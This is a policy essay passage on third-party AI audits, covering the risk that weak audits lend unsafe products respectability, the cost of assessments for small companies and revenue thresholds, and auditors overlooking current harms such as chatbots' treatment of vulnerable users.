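An audit can make an unsafe product look respectable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* notes that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend, so even an honest auditor may approve a dangerous model. Clear statements of scope and assurance level would help expert readers, but many customers will see only that a company passed. The law can do more by not rewarding weak audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that protecting developers from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified people would make things worse. Regulators also need the power to restrict a product whatever its audit concluded.

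Cost is a problem for small companies. An audit at the lowest assurance level might cost $300,000. That is 0.06 percent of revenue for a developer at Illinois's threshold of $500 million, but 6 percent for a start-up with $5 million. Desai warns that if smaller firms cannot afford assessments, part of the market will go unchecked, and some start-ups might never launch a product. Revenue thresholds solve most of this problem but could exempt a small company with a dangerous model, such as one trained on data about viruses. A regulator could require a narrow test of that danger instead of a full audit, and public funds could pay for it. The regulator could also quickly exempt companies that a threshold covered by mistake.

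Auditors may also concentrate on catastrophes and neglect people whom AI already harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which has set out eight conditions for effective assessment, lists this among the ways a badly designed system could fail. The risk is real because auditors often start from developers' safety frameworks, most of which concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The four risk categories that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover are broader and include emotional dependence and encouragement to self-harm. Detecting discrimination by a particular hiring tool or hospital app would still require an audit of that product. A supervisor could also require auditors to review the most frequently reported harms. The auditor of a popular companion chatbot would then have to examine how it treats lonely or suicidal users, even if the developer's framework doesn't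 cover them.
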